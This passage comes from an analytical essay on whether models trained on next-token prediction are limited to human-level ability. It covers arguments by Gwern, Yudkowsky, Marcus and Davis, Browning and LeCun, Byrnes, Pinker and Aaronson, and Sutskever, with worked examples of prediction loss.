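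People read expected words faster, so reading times can be used to compare how people and models predict text without asking anyone to guess. In early studies, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), this holds only up to a point, after which better prediction makes the match worse. The paper attributes this to the models' memory, which far exceeds that of readers. This suggests that the best models no longer predict the way people do, though reading times don't show who predicts better.

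### Better at predicting, worse at writing

*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the forum version of the study, credits a user called FactorialCode with making the same claim in answer to the 2020 question. On this evidence, language models were already better than people at prediction when OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, before Gwern calculated that they would reach human level in 2027 or 2038.

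But GPT-2 was nowhere near human level at writing. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them and use every clue, including clues that make no difference to whether a text is coherent. For example, a commenter in another thread had suggested that GPT-3 might be better than a person at predicting whether someone will write "That's" or "That is".

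A model can predict a passage better than a person overall while doing far worse where understanding matters, because small advantages on many easy tokens add up. Suppose that in a passage of 1,000 tokens, 980 depend on habit, spelling and stock phrases, and the model's loss on each is 0.2 lower than the person's. The other 20 depend on following the argument, and the model's loss on each is 3 higher. The model's loss is then 196 lower on the first group and 60 higher on the second, so its total loss is 136 lower than the person's.

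The theory failed the test that the participants had agreed to in 2020. A model can match people's average loss without matching their reasoning, and reaching human-level loss is not a milestone for general intelligence. This also removes Gwern's reason for treating 0.7 bits as the point where a model could replace human writers.

The prediction of lasting blind spots doesn't follow, though, because the model in the example can still gain at least 60 nats on the 20 difficult tokens, and its gains on the easy ones will run out. Gwern's claim that the remaining loss gets deeper can still be true, but the deep part starts at a different point than he thought, and a model may reach a lower average loss than people before it gets there. The measurement also supports the wider reply in one respect, since it shows that the people who write the internet are far from the lowest possible loss on it.

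### Factoring 8,633

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, stated the reply most fully in April 2023, in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*. He asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet, and to consider whether this could require more intelligence than the smartest person who wrote any of it had.

His main example is a list whose lines each give the product of two primes, followed by the primes. To write such a line, someone picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and puts 8,633 in front. A predictor gets 8,633 first and has to factor it. If it can't, and can determine only that the factors have two digits each, it might spread its probability evenly over the 21 two-digit primes, for a loss of 3.04 on the first factor. A predictor that can factor has no loss on that factor, provided the smaller prime always comes first.

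The example also shows that the extra difficulty is in the computation and doesn't show up in the entropy. Suppose the list draws equally often on all 210 pairs of different two-digit primes. A perfect predictor's total loss per line is then log 210, or about 5.35, whether the product comes first or last, so the two lists are equally unpredictable by the cross-entropy formula. But the predictor only has to multiply when the product comes last, whereas it has to factor when the product comes first, which for primes hundreds of digits long is beyond any known method on an ordinary computer.

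Yudkowsky gave several more examples of text that is harder to predict than to write. A text may list scrambled codes followed by the passwords that produced them. People may polish an essay for days, but a model must predict each word in a couple of hundred steps of computation. Someone asked for random words can say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo" without effort, but only an extraordinary mind could give "mongo" a 20% chance beforehand. Yudkowsky also cited a remark by Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI that text is a shadow of the processes behind it.

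The same argument applies to human error. An actress who knows a man well enough to guess which mistakes he will make can play him convincingly, mistakes included, without being prone to them herself. Likewise, a perfect predictor of human text need not be as fallible as the people who wrote the text. But the actress still makes the mistakes on stage, and whatever she knows beyond her character stays hidden unless someone finds a way to ask for it.

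*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 blog post, retells the argument with an example it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors facing an unknown disease write down that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. They can record this without a theory of the disease, but someone who had to predict the word "fever" would benefit from one. The post claims only that there is no clear ceiling, and explicitly does not claim that models are smarter than people.

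### What the loss rewards and what training finds

Yudkowsky went further and called it a mathematical truth that the training task is "harder than being an actual human". Critics objected, as they did to the causal-process reply, that the comparison makes little sense because the brain's own prediction task is just as open-ended. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the theory of predictive coding, which holds that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and adjusting itself when it is wrong.

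Comparing the two tasks requires specifying how well each must be done. People can live a human life but can't predict text at GPT-4's level, and GPT-4 can do the second but not the first, so neither task is simply harder. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant something narrower, that human ability is not enough to solve the prediction task. He was replying to people who think imitating humans can never require more than human ability. His critics mostly accepted the narrower claim. One reviewer complained that the post switches between a bold claim and a modest one, and preferred *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* because it keeps to the modest one.

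A more damaging objection is that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly is no guide to how capable a program will become by training on it. One commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in a sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. In practice, a program trained on it will win a third of its games by choosing at random and never improve.

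Training fails on the encrypted game because partly solving the code wins no extra games. The same problem applies to products of large primes and scrambled passwords, so Yudkowsky's clearest examples are his weakest evidence about real models. He said himself that GPT obviously wouldn't factor large numbers. Training can improve a model in small steps on the doctors' notes, because a vague idea that coughs precede fevers helps a little and a better idea of the disease helps more. The reply is stronger for real models the more the rest of the internet resembles the notes rather than the codes. Gwern's table suggests that much of it does, at least up to the level of fluent prose. Nobody in this dispute had measured how much of the loss remaining past the human level could be removed in small steps.

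A network also has limited capacity, and trying to guess "mongo" would waste a lot of it, as would trying to guess lottery numbers. For mistakes that people make regularly, the most efficient way to predict them may be to copy the process that causes them. A network could then become a good predictor largely by learning to think as people do, which is roughly what those who believe in a human-level ceiling expect.

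Another commenter proposed a way to test this by experiment. A model can directly predict how a news story will end, or it can predict what a person would write while reasoning step by step about the ending, and use that person's conclusion. If the direct prediction is better, the model has learned things about the news that it didn't get by copying human reasoning. If predicting the person's reasoning works better, much of the model's useful thinking consists of steps it learned from people. The commenter thought each method would be better in some respects, and that imitating human steps would be more useful for most paid work. A model that predicted perfectly would have almost no use for the human steps, but the commenter expected AI to transform the world well before models reached that point.

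The remaining argument is a reply to the premise that all three versions share. The fact that people wrote a text doesn't make human ability enough to predict it, so the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model can write as well as the best writers in its training data. The reply doesn't establish how far a given network will improve, or whether a user would see the result. A skeptic who accepts all of it can still expect GPT-N to run out of data, parameters or useful gradients while it is worse than people at everything except predicting the next word.

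## Skeptics' essays: a limit below human level

The best-known skeptics of 2020–2022 expected a text predictor to fall short of human understanding, however much text it read. Most did not claim that it would reach human level and stop there. Their view also implies that no text predictor would ever be more capable than people, but it doesn't support the cross-entropy argument for an imitation ceiling. That argument concerns a model at the minimum of the loss, which would make human mistakes as often as humans do. The skeptics pointed to mistakes that hardly any adult would make, which suggest a model still far from the minimum. They therefore needed an argument that more training wouldn't help enough, and they didn't agree on one.

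Different evidence also counts against each claim. A model that reasoned as well as a person would refute the skeptics but not the imitation ceiling, since it wouldn't have exceeded human level.

### Cranberry juice and a bathing suit

In August 2020, *MIT Technology Review* published *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an essay in which the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis tested GPT-3 on short stories about everyday life. OpenAI hadn't given them access, so their colleague Douglas Summers-Stay ran the prompts.

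In one story, you pour yourself a glass of cranberry juice and absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice. It looks okay, but you have a bad cold and can't smell anything. You are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In another, a defense lawyer getting ready for court finds that his suit pants are stained, but his bathing suit is clean, stylish and expensive. In GPT-3's continuation, he wears the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff shows him to the courtroom.

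Marcus and Davis argued that GPT-3 makes mistakes because it learns "about text and how people use words in relation to other words" and never infers anything about the world. They said it wrote "You are now dead" because a phrase like that often follows phrases like "so you drink it". They predicted that more data would make the language more fluent but not produce "trustworthy intelligence". Their evidence was that GPT-3 had the same kinds of problems as the much smaller GPT-2.

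The juice story tests both what a model has learned about juice and how well it predicts where a story is going. A writer who mentions that you sniffed the glass and couldn't smell anything is usually preparing the reader for poison. A good predictor should therefore give some probability to your death, even if it has learned that grape juice is harmless. When the testers rewrote the story as a long question with two options, "dangerous" and "safe", GPT-3 chose "safe". This is weak evidence that it had learned the juice was harmless, because a random guess would be right half the time.

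Marcus and Davis expected optimists to argue from such successes that GPT-3 had the knowledge and failed only because of the wording. They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will get the right answer. This problem resembles the earlier one of who will supply the intelligent lines in a prompt. It is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but a weaker reason to think that GPT-3 had no latent ability.

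The results for their full list of 157 prompts were mixed: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these numbers essentially meaningless because they had first tried the prompts in AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and dropped the ones that the game handled well. If they screened every prompt this way, a version of GPT-3 had already failed on each one, yet nearly half then got a good answer. That is unreliable, but a model that knew nothing about juice or courtrooms would have been unlikely to succeed so often. Some of the verdicts are also debatable. In one story, a diner tries to drink soup with eyeglasses and then asks to share a neighbour's spoon. They marked this as a failure on the grounds that nobody in a restaurant shares a spoon.

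Stephen Downes, who writes about learning and technology, replied that these were linguistic mistakes that happened to match factual errors, and he looked to another tenfold increase in data for improvement. In June 2022 Alexander reported in *My Bet* that a newer version of GPT-3 clearly got four of six previously failed prompts right. In *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023), a forum user gave GPT-4 all the prompts Alexander had quoted, including those from the 2020 essay, and told it to keep its answers under about 50 words. GPT-4 answered every one correctly.

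Commenters suspected that GPT-4 had seen these famous prompts in training. One pointed out that web pages about them mostly quote GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that copied those pages would presumably have repeated that the juice drinker dies. Another reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well. But the public version of GPT-4 had received further training beyond text prediction, so its success doesn't show that text prediction alone removed the errors.

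### What Marcus and Alexander forecast

In June 2022, the bloggers argued about whether such failures reveal a missing component. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus granted that newer models were getting more answers right, but thought they still lacked "cognitive models of the world". He offered to bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture as GPT-3 but more data, he and Davis would still find, within a day, many failures in its physical, temporal and causal reasoning.

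In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander turned down the bet because he also expected them to find many failures. A bet on whether failures exist would have been a poor test anyway, because the argument about scaling was about how quickly they become rarer. Someone who tries 500 prompts in a day will find about ten failures even if the model is right 98% of the time.

Alexander argued from the networks' sizes. GPT-2 had about a billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and he put the human brain at 100 trillion, an estimate he called irresponsible. By that estimate, GPT-2 was 100,000 times smaller than the brain and reasoned badly, while GPT-3 was 1,000 times smaller and reasoned noticeably better. He didn't see how anyone could conclude from this that a brain-sized network would fail. However, the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 doesn't show that progress will continue,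 and he was close to 50–50 on his own theory of the brain.

He also asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had asked GPT-3. She got 73% right and GPT-3 got 63%. One child is a tiny sample, but the example is a fair reply to the idea that a ridiculous answer proves a mechanism is missing. Children usually stop giving such answers as they grow up, without gaining a new part of the brain.

Alexander then gave five forecasts. AGI (artificial general intelligence) roughly means a system that can do any intellectual work people can. "Neurosymbolic" systems, which Marcus favoured, combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

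| Alexander's forecast | His confidence | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030, a deep-learning language model that Marcus admits is significantly better | 97% | Much better models exist; the forecast depends on his admission |
| Before 2030, one that makes few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old | 66% | Looks likely, but nobody agreed on a test |
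| AGI, when it comes, descends from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3 | 90% | Open |
| The same, and without a shift to neurosymbolic systems that people deliberately add | 66% | Open |
| The same, and without any other paradigm shift | 40% | Open |

The last three forecasts can't be settled until most people agree that AGI exists. Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He evidently didn't think it had arrived by June 2026.

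These forecasts are less favourable to pure scaling than the argument that accompanies them. Each of the last three includes the one before it, so Alexander's figures imply a 24% probability for AGI that descends from GPT-3's kind of deep learning but needs a neurosymbolic shift like the one Marcus wanted. They imply 60% for AGI that either needs some paradigm shift or comes from another line of research. None of the five forecasts requires a model trained on text prediction alone, so a model with further training could fulfil all of them.

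Marcus has since said that his main claim in 2022 was that scaling up training data alone would not solve reasoning or hallucinations (a model's confident false statements). This claim is narrower than the claim that language models would keep failing, and GPT-4's answers to the old prompts don't contradict it.

### Language as a narrow channel

Marcus thought the problem was learning from statistics, but the philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it was learning only from language. Browning and LeCun made their argument in *AI and the limits of language*, which the magazine *Noema* published in August 2022.

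They accepted that predicting text gives a model some genuine understanding. Most puzzles have few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a model has to learn something about solving them in order to predict the solutions. But words carry little information by themselves. They work well for distinct objects and the relations between them, and badly for irregular shapes, the brushwork of a painting or the movements that keep a surfer upright. People can communicate through such a narrow channel because they already share a knowledge of the world that they never put into words. A model with only the words is like a student who has picked up a professor's jargon. Browning and LeCun predicted that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", even if its training lasted until the heat death of the universe. (GPT-3's own developers had raised a related worry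 about its lack of experience of the physical world.)

Even if each sentence conveys little, a large collection can convey a great deal, as the lost tourists' diaries conveyed a street map piece by piece in the earlier example. The surfer's balance supports Browning and LeCun's argument better, because few surfers could describe it usefully even in a thousand diaries.

Browning and LeCun also made two claims that were easier to check. The first was that a language model can explain long division without being able to do it. Long division is an odd example of knowledge that can't be put into language, since it consists entirely of writing down symbols according to rules. The second was that these models have the memory and attention span of roughly a paragraph. GPT-3 could read 2,048 tokens, or about 1,600 words, although Browning and LeCun may have meant how much of that text it could use.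 Later models can take in whole books. Both claims described weaknesses of the models of the time, and fixing them didn't require physical experience.

Browning and LeCun's main prediction is hard to test because it is about resembling human intelligence. A system could be nothing like a person and still write better proofs than any mathematician, so they gave no reason to expect a human-level limit on work that people do entirely in symbols. They also thought neural networks were excellent at learning from images and movement, so their argument doesn't apply to a network that learns from those as well as from text.

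In *Language Models Understand Us, Poorly*, Moore (2022) made a more cautious case to language researchers. He argued that words alone leave much of what people mean unspecified, and that limited resources may keep scaled-up models from approaching understanding. Developers could prove this prediction wrong by finding enough data and computing power, whereas Browning and LeCun thought no amount would be enough.

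### Byrnes on learning new concepts

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes looked for the limit in the Transformer, the type of neural network GPT-3 uses, rather than in its training text. He had so little confidence in the argument that he almost deleted it before posting. In 2023 he added a note telling readers not to assume he still agreed with "all or even most" of it.

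Unlike Marcus and Davis, he strongly believed that GPT-3 had captured human-like concepts and could combine them much as people do, but he thought it did so inefficiently. He thought the brain holds a huge collection of small models of the world, such as one for "purple" and one for "jar", and searches for a combination that fits what it perceives. If nothing fits, it can keep searching, which is why someone can stare at a picture for a minute before suddenly seeing the camouflaged animal in it. He guessed that GPT-3 had learned to approximate this search with a different kind of calculation, and only for situations like those in its training text.

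He expected this to make GPT-N slow to learn new concepts. His example was quantum capacitance, from physics. He thought GPT-N would learn to use the term properly if it read a great many texts that used it, but he doubted that one good explanation in training would be enough, although it might be for a physics student. He doubted even more that GPT-N could invent the concept. He accepted that a model can quickly pick up an idea from its prompt, but thought this could take it only "a couple steps of inferential distance" from concepts common in its training text.

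He also thought that GPT-3's 96 layers limited how long it could think. If a Transformer uses all its layers to imitate the first tenth of a second of a brain's search, it has none left to imitate the rest. But that limit applies to each token separately, and a model that writes out its reasoning uses all 96 layers again for every new token. A thousand tokens of reasoning allow up to 96,000 layers of computation in sequence, although only the written token passes from the end of one run to the start of the next. Writing down an intermediate fact helped in this way in the later experiments by Abreu and colleagues.

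The same experiments partly support his worry about concepts, since the model usually failed to combine facts it knew when it had to answer immediately. A more direct test would be to include one clear explanation of an invented concept in a base model's training text and then ask questions that require understanding the concept.

Byrnes came closer to the imitation ceiling than the other skeptics, because he expected GPT-N to stay near the concepts that people already use. His limit allows GPT-N to go a step or two beyond those concepts. But the limit comes from how a Transformer learns, so a different kind of network trained on the same text might not have it.

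### Einstein at a thousand times the speed

Later in June 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (2022) on his blog. The post contains the psychologist Steven Pinker's view of scaling, Aaronson's answer, and Pinker's reply.

Pinker first separated the question of whether people think the way GPT-3 works from the question of how to build better AI. As evidence that people don't think that way, he pointed out that GPT-3 needed half a trillion words, or about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children get pretty good at language after three years. He also remarked in passing that people aren't particularly good at extrapolating text. Shlegeris and colleagues published their measurements of this two months later.

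He doubted that a larger model would avoid the blunders that Marcus and Davis had found. He thought enormous training sets would at best compensate for the lack of a world model, an internal representation of how things behave. In his view, even a model without blunders wouldn't be approaching general intelligence, a concept he considered meaningless. He defined intelligence as the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. By that definition, there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and he expected engineers to produce only "better and better gadgets".

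Nothing in this implies a ceiling at human level. Pinker wrote that an artificial system can match or exceed a natural one while working differently, as airplanes do. He also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them, because it wasn't set up to deal with people's intentions. People now use later models, which have had further training, for all three.

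Aaronson, who was about to spend a year at OpenAI, admitted that he couldn't define general intelligence or superintelligence either. But he described an AI that nearly everyone would call superintelligent, one that says whatever Albert Einstein would say in any situation but thinks a thousand times faster. Given what Einstein knew about physics in 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. The arithmetic is right, since a thousandth of a year is just under nine hours and a thousandth of ten years is under four days. After a year, it would have had the thoughts Einstein would have had in a thousand years at his peak.

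Aaronson imagined an AI that worked like a sped-up Einstein, if necessary by simulating his brain neuron by neuron, though he didn't expect real AI to copy people so exactly. He then added equally fast versions of John von Neumann, Jane Austen and Pinker, all able to work with thousands of copies of themselves. He argued that this would plainly count as superintelligence, so whether anyone can build it is a question for engineers, and he didn't claim to know the answer.

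Pinker replied that AI wasn't heading toward a sped-up Einstein, because Einstein had thought by picturing physical situations and manipulating equations, not by absorbing patterns from billions of solved problems. He added that Einstein was not a genius in many areas, so a machine that gave Einstein's opinions on quantum physics or world government in seconds instead of years might not seem superintelligent.

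Then Pinker turned to speed. The number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching through them a thousand times faster makes little difference. If a theory takes *n* bits to write down, there are 2ⁿ candidates of that length, and in the same time a thousandfold speed-up lets a blind search reach theories that are longer by only

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

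In his view, discovery depends on searching in the right small region, which depends on the quality of the intelligence. Discovery also depends on particle accelerators, laboratories and clinical trials, which produce data only as fast as the physical world allows. He wrote that even with strokes of genius, the pace would be "capped by empirical reality".

In the comments, Aaronson called the argument about search a switcheroo, because his hypothetical AI already had Einstein's talent for finding the right region before he sped it up. This answers Pinker's objection for the discoveries Einstein actually made. A thousandfold speedup adds only about ten bits to a search, which is a small gain if the search would otherwise fail, but it shortens a successful ten-year search to four days.

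Pinker's point about experiments is harder to get around. Suppose that a share *w* of the time a discovery takes goes on waiting for data, and that thinking becomes 1,000 times faster while the waiting stays the same. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{w+\frac{1-w}{1000}}$$

| Share of the time spent waiting for data | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 91 times |
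| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times |

Mathematics is near the top of the table and clinical medicine near the bottom. One commenter argued that some physics belongs near the top too. He thought the theoretical basis for special relativity was in place by 1862, so a fast enough thinker could have found the theory 43 years before Einstein did.

Davis raised a different objection to the example. He imagined speeding up a mediocre scientist of 1910 who rejected relativity, atoms and Darwinian evolution. He thought this scientist would produce thousands of mediocre papers and no breakthroughs. He was willing to believe that a faster Einstein would have produced the great papers of 1905 within a day, but he didn't think anyone could be confident about how much more Einstein would have achieved.

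The sped-up Einstein example assumes that the imitation ceiling holds completely. The machine never writes anything that Einstein couldn't have written, but it would still outpace every living physicist, at least where experiments aren't the bottleneck. "More capable than humans" can refer to the quality of each piece of work or to how much good work a system finishes in a year, and the skill version limits only the quality. Anyone reassured by the idea that AI might level off at human ability, as frontier64 was, also needs a reason to think that human-level AI would be slow or scarce.

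Speed was probably the easier part of Aaronson's example, since OpenAI's models were reportedly producing large amounts of text by 2024. The harder question is whether a text predictor's words can be as good as Einstein's.

The debate continued the next month in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, where Pinker compared "superintelligence" to "superpower". Anyone can imagine Superman and would recognise him, he argued, but that doesn't make him possible, and nobody expects athletes to turn into him if they only take enough steroids. Aaronson replied that this was no longer an objection to the concept of superintelligence, only to the chance of building it. He saw no reason to think that the human brain was near the physical limit, since it evolved to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy. Pinker's warning about steroids is still fair to anyone who extends a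 trend line without knowing what produces the trend.

### The part of thinking that people don't write down

Aaronson could fall back on simulating Einstein's brain, but a model trained on text would have only Einstein's writing. In the same month, Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, that writing leaves out most of what matters. Item 32 includes the sentence "Words only trace our real thoughts." He wrote that the underlying parts of human thought are not available for imitation and "can't be put in any dataset". He therefore thought it "hard and probably impossible" to build a powerful AI purely by imitating human words or other contents that people can read. The exception was a system "powerful enough to contain inner intelligences figuring out the humans", which he said would no longer really be working as imitative human thought.

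The passage comes from a group of items about how hard it is to understand what an AI is thinking. Yudkowsky was arguing that if nobody can build a powerful AI out of thoughts that people can read, then people can't make one safe by reading its thoughts. He wasn't reassuring readers that language models would stay weak.

He agreed with Browning and LeCun that text omits something essential, but he thought the missing part was the thinking behind the words rather than knowledge of the physical world. The exception also allows a text predictor to become powerful by working out what the text doesn't show. Ten months later, he made that possibility the main subject of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*.

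Published mathematics tends to leave out failed attempts. If a mathematician abandons nine attempts for every proof that works and publishes only the proof, a model trained on the journals gets one attempt in ten, and no examples of someone noticing that an approach is failing and going back. In the discussion of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a commenter wrote that GPT-4, when given integration problems, would try various substitutions and tended to give up and suggest a numerical answer if they didn't work. The commenter suspected that this was because most documents, even those that show every step of the solution, leave out the false starts.

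That is one person's impression of one model, and GPT-4 may have given up for other reasons. Some text, such as forum threads and laboratory notebooks, does record failed attempts, so a model could learn a little about backtracking from it.

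## Researcher interviews, and asking for an author better than any real one

Interviews with AI researchers also covered how much of a person gets into their writing. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022, mostly about the future of AI and its risks. Gates chose 92 at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. The other five were recommended and tended to be more senior. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, so they were a different group from the people arguing on LessWrong.

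The sample wasn't neutral, though. Gates recruited by email, offered payment, and estimated that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied. Those who did were probably more sociable than average, had more time, or wanted the money.

In May 2022 Gates released 11 transcripts with the post *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* and expected to keep the other 86 private. Many of the researchers later agreed to publication, and the *AI Risk Discussions website* now has 83 anonymised transcripts, tagged quotations and a statistical analysis.

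The main findings don't include how many researchers thought that human data limits language models, so they can't show a consensus either way. The closest result is about AGI. At some point in the conversation, 75% of the researchers said that humanity would eventually build it, and 22% said it never would. The most common reason for saying never was that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress. That reason is closer to the skeptics' essays than to the claim that imitation caps AI at human level, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the training text.

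One anonymous interviewee did argue from the training text. This researcher saw GPT-3 as a crowd of personalities drawn from the internet, and thought that switching between them would interfere with making and carrying out plans. The argument resembles the average-author version, except that the supposed problem is too many voices rather than one mediocre voice.

Gwern replied in the comments that a prompt can specify the author's identity. Typing "Gwern says" takes about four tokens, which he put at under 40 bits of information. Picking out one person among eight billion takes about 33 bits. When he tried it, GPT-3 generated text recommending a collection of rationality essays and crediting them to Scott Alexander, a writer in the same circle, although Yudkowsky wrote them.

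David Duvenaud, a professor who agreed to be named in his interview, expected AI to go past human level. In Gates (2022), *Interview with David Duvenaud*, he guessed that expensive systems would do some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, reasonably well within five or ten years, but said it might well take 10 or 20 years longer. He thought "stronger-than-human AI" would come later. He also said that once developers have one expert system they can copy it, the same concern about quantity that Aaronson raised with his sped-up Einstein. He didn't discuss whether human data would limit such systems.

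### Training a model on one person

In the interview about GPT-3's personalities, Gates suggested that with enough data, a developer could train the model on one personality and not have to worry about other agents inside it. A commenter took this as a proposal for a safe imitation of one particular human. On that reading, the skill version of the claim becomes a safety plan, because a model that can't exceed the person it imitates should be no more dangerous than that person.

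The interviewee objected that this would take an enormous amount of text. Someone who writes 1,000 words a day for 50 years produces about 18 million words, and GPT-3 trained on roughly 13,000 times as many.

The commenter thought that even a model that learned perfectly from every word would fail, because most of what a person knows never gets into their writing. The commenter had learned far more about George Washington than they had ever written down, so no model trained from scratch on their writing could match their knowledge of him. This is the knowledge version of the claim applied to one person, and in this case it is right. The ceiling is even lower than usual, because the model would have less knowledge than its only author.

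Training a model on the whole internet closes much of this gap, because other people have written about Washington. The remaining gap is what nearly everyone leaves out, such as the mathematician's abandoned attempts.

The commenter then proposed recording what the person takes in as well as what they write. A lifetime of video and sound would contain everything the person had learned about Washington, but also every book and web page they had read. A model trained to predict all of that would have to model the other authors too, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Another suggestion was to use one style instead of one person, such as legal prose, of which there are probably a billion pages. That might be enough text, but thousands of lawyers wrote it.

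### Sutskever on mystery novels and chess

*What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (Greenberg, October 2022) is an interview with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on the podcast *Clearer Thinking*. Sutskever explained the link between prediction and understanding using the example of a mystery novel. On the last page, the next word is the name of the culprit, which the detective is about to reveal. A system that has followed the plot closely might narrow the culprit down to two or three suspects. If it predicts the name well, it has probably understood something important about the book.

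With eight equally likely suspects, the loss on the culprit's name is 2.08, and narrowing them down to two reduces it to 0.69. Like Yudkowsky's list of products and primes, the novel is harder to predict than to write, at least at that word, because the author can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards.

The example has two weaknesses. A model might do fairly well by learning that the culprit is seldom the obvious suspect, without following any clues. Attentive human readers can also solve mysteries, so success would show only human-level understanding. Nobody could have tested GPT-3 this way on a full-length novel, which was far too long for it to process at once.

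Sutskever was more cautious about whether models could go beyond their data. He described GPT-3's abilities as a "reflection and interpolation" of what people do in online text. He also relayed an argument from a blog post that a scaled-up but otherwise unchanged GPT would probably not beat the world chess champion, and that the outcome would depend on whether someone had happened to upload a lot of extremely good chess. This is the skill version of the claim, with chess programs counted as authors.

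He still expected scaling to go extremely far, with some gaps left to fill. GPT-3 could talk about more topics than any person, but a person who studied one topic knew it more deeply. He expected later models to gain depth. He also responded to the objection that Browning and LeCun had published two months earlier, betting that a model wouldn't need a body because the vast amount of data on the internet could probably compensate.

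### A person who doesn't exist

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever whether next-token prediction could only match human performance. Sutskever disputed that limit. He agreed that, on the surface, a system that learns to predict people can only copy them. But if the network is smart enough, he said, you can ask it what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. He said such a person may not exist, but the network has a good chance of working out how they would behave.

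Patel asked where the network would get that insight. Sutskever answered that it would come from regular people's data. He said that to predict people's words well enough, a network has to learn what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. It should then be able to guess what someone with a given set of characteristics would do, even someone with "far greater mental ability than the rest of us". He thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

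Prompting for an author better than any real one goes further than putting intelligent lines into the context, which only makes the model write like the best authors it has learned from. Sutskever replied that the network has learned how writing changes with the author's ability, and the prompt specifies a higher ability than any real author has.

Suppose that authors' abilities run from 1 to 10 and that an author of ability *s* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability

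$$P(\text{solves})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,d-s}}$$

For a problem of difficulty 11, the curve gives these chances:

| Author | Ability | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|
| A good real author | 8 | 5% |
| The best real author | 10 | 27% |
| An imagined author | 12 | 73% |
| A more distant imagined author | 14 | 95% |

A model that had learned this curve from real authors could extend it to 12 or 14. However, a curve that levels off at 30% might fit the real authors equally well, and no training text would correct a model that learned the wrong curve. The result therefore depends on how the network generalises.

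Predicting that someone would solve a problem is also different from solving it. Anyone can predict that a much better mathematician would finish a proof, but to write what that mathematician would write, the model has to find the proof itself.

So the reply is most convincing where greater ability means doing more of what the model can already do. If better authors check their calculations more often and consider more alternatives, a model could continue both trends past the best of them. Duvenaud had described a related problem in his interview. A program that learns what people want from what they do shouldn't conclude that a distracted driver wanted to crash. It has to work out what the driver would have done without the mistake. A text predictor that separated people's aims from their slips in this way could imitate a person who makes no slips, and such a person would be better than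 any real author at long calculations. But if greater ability requires a new idea, continuing the trend doesn't reveal what the idea is.

Sutskever's answer also covers an easier case, in which the imagined person combines qualities that real people have separately. The training text may include nothing written by a physicist with a novelist's ear for dialogue, but it contains plenty of physics and plenty of dialogue. The model would have to combine these qualities but wouldn't need to exceed the human range in either. Success would support the earlier argument about matching every specialist at once, but it would be little evidence that a model could match a mind greater than all of them.

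Chess would allow a cleaner test. Developers could train a base model on games labelled with the players' ratings, none above 2000, and then prompt it for a game between two players rated 2800. If it played clearly above 2000 with ordinary sampling, it would have extrapolated. Lowering the temperature would spoil the test, because that can raise the model's playing strength without extrapolation. ChessFormer doesn't show whether a model can extrapolate this way, because it was not given the players' ratings.

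### A heading that announces a proof

A user can also use the same trick to request a document that doesn't exist instead of a person. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed, has no accepted proof. A user could give a base model a page headed "A verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis" and let it continue.

Most people who write such pages have flawed proofs, and a good predictor's output will reflect that. The heading has the same problem as frontier64's sentence about breaking the light barrier, because it suggests an unpromising kind of author. Suppose the training text has 1,000 pages that announce a proof, and every proof is flawed. A standard rule estimates the chance of something that has never happened in *n* trials as 1/(*n* + 2), so the model would give the next page about a 0.1% chance of being genuine and would most likely continue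 with another flawed proof.

More detail could help. If the page also names the journal that accepted the proof and the program that checked it, and these details are 10,000 times likelier on a genuine page than on a flawed one, the chance rises to about 91%. But the prompt can only tell the model which kind of document to write:

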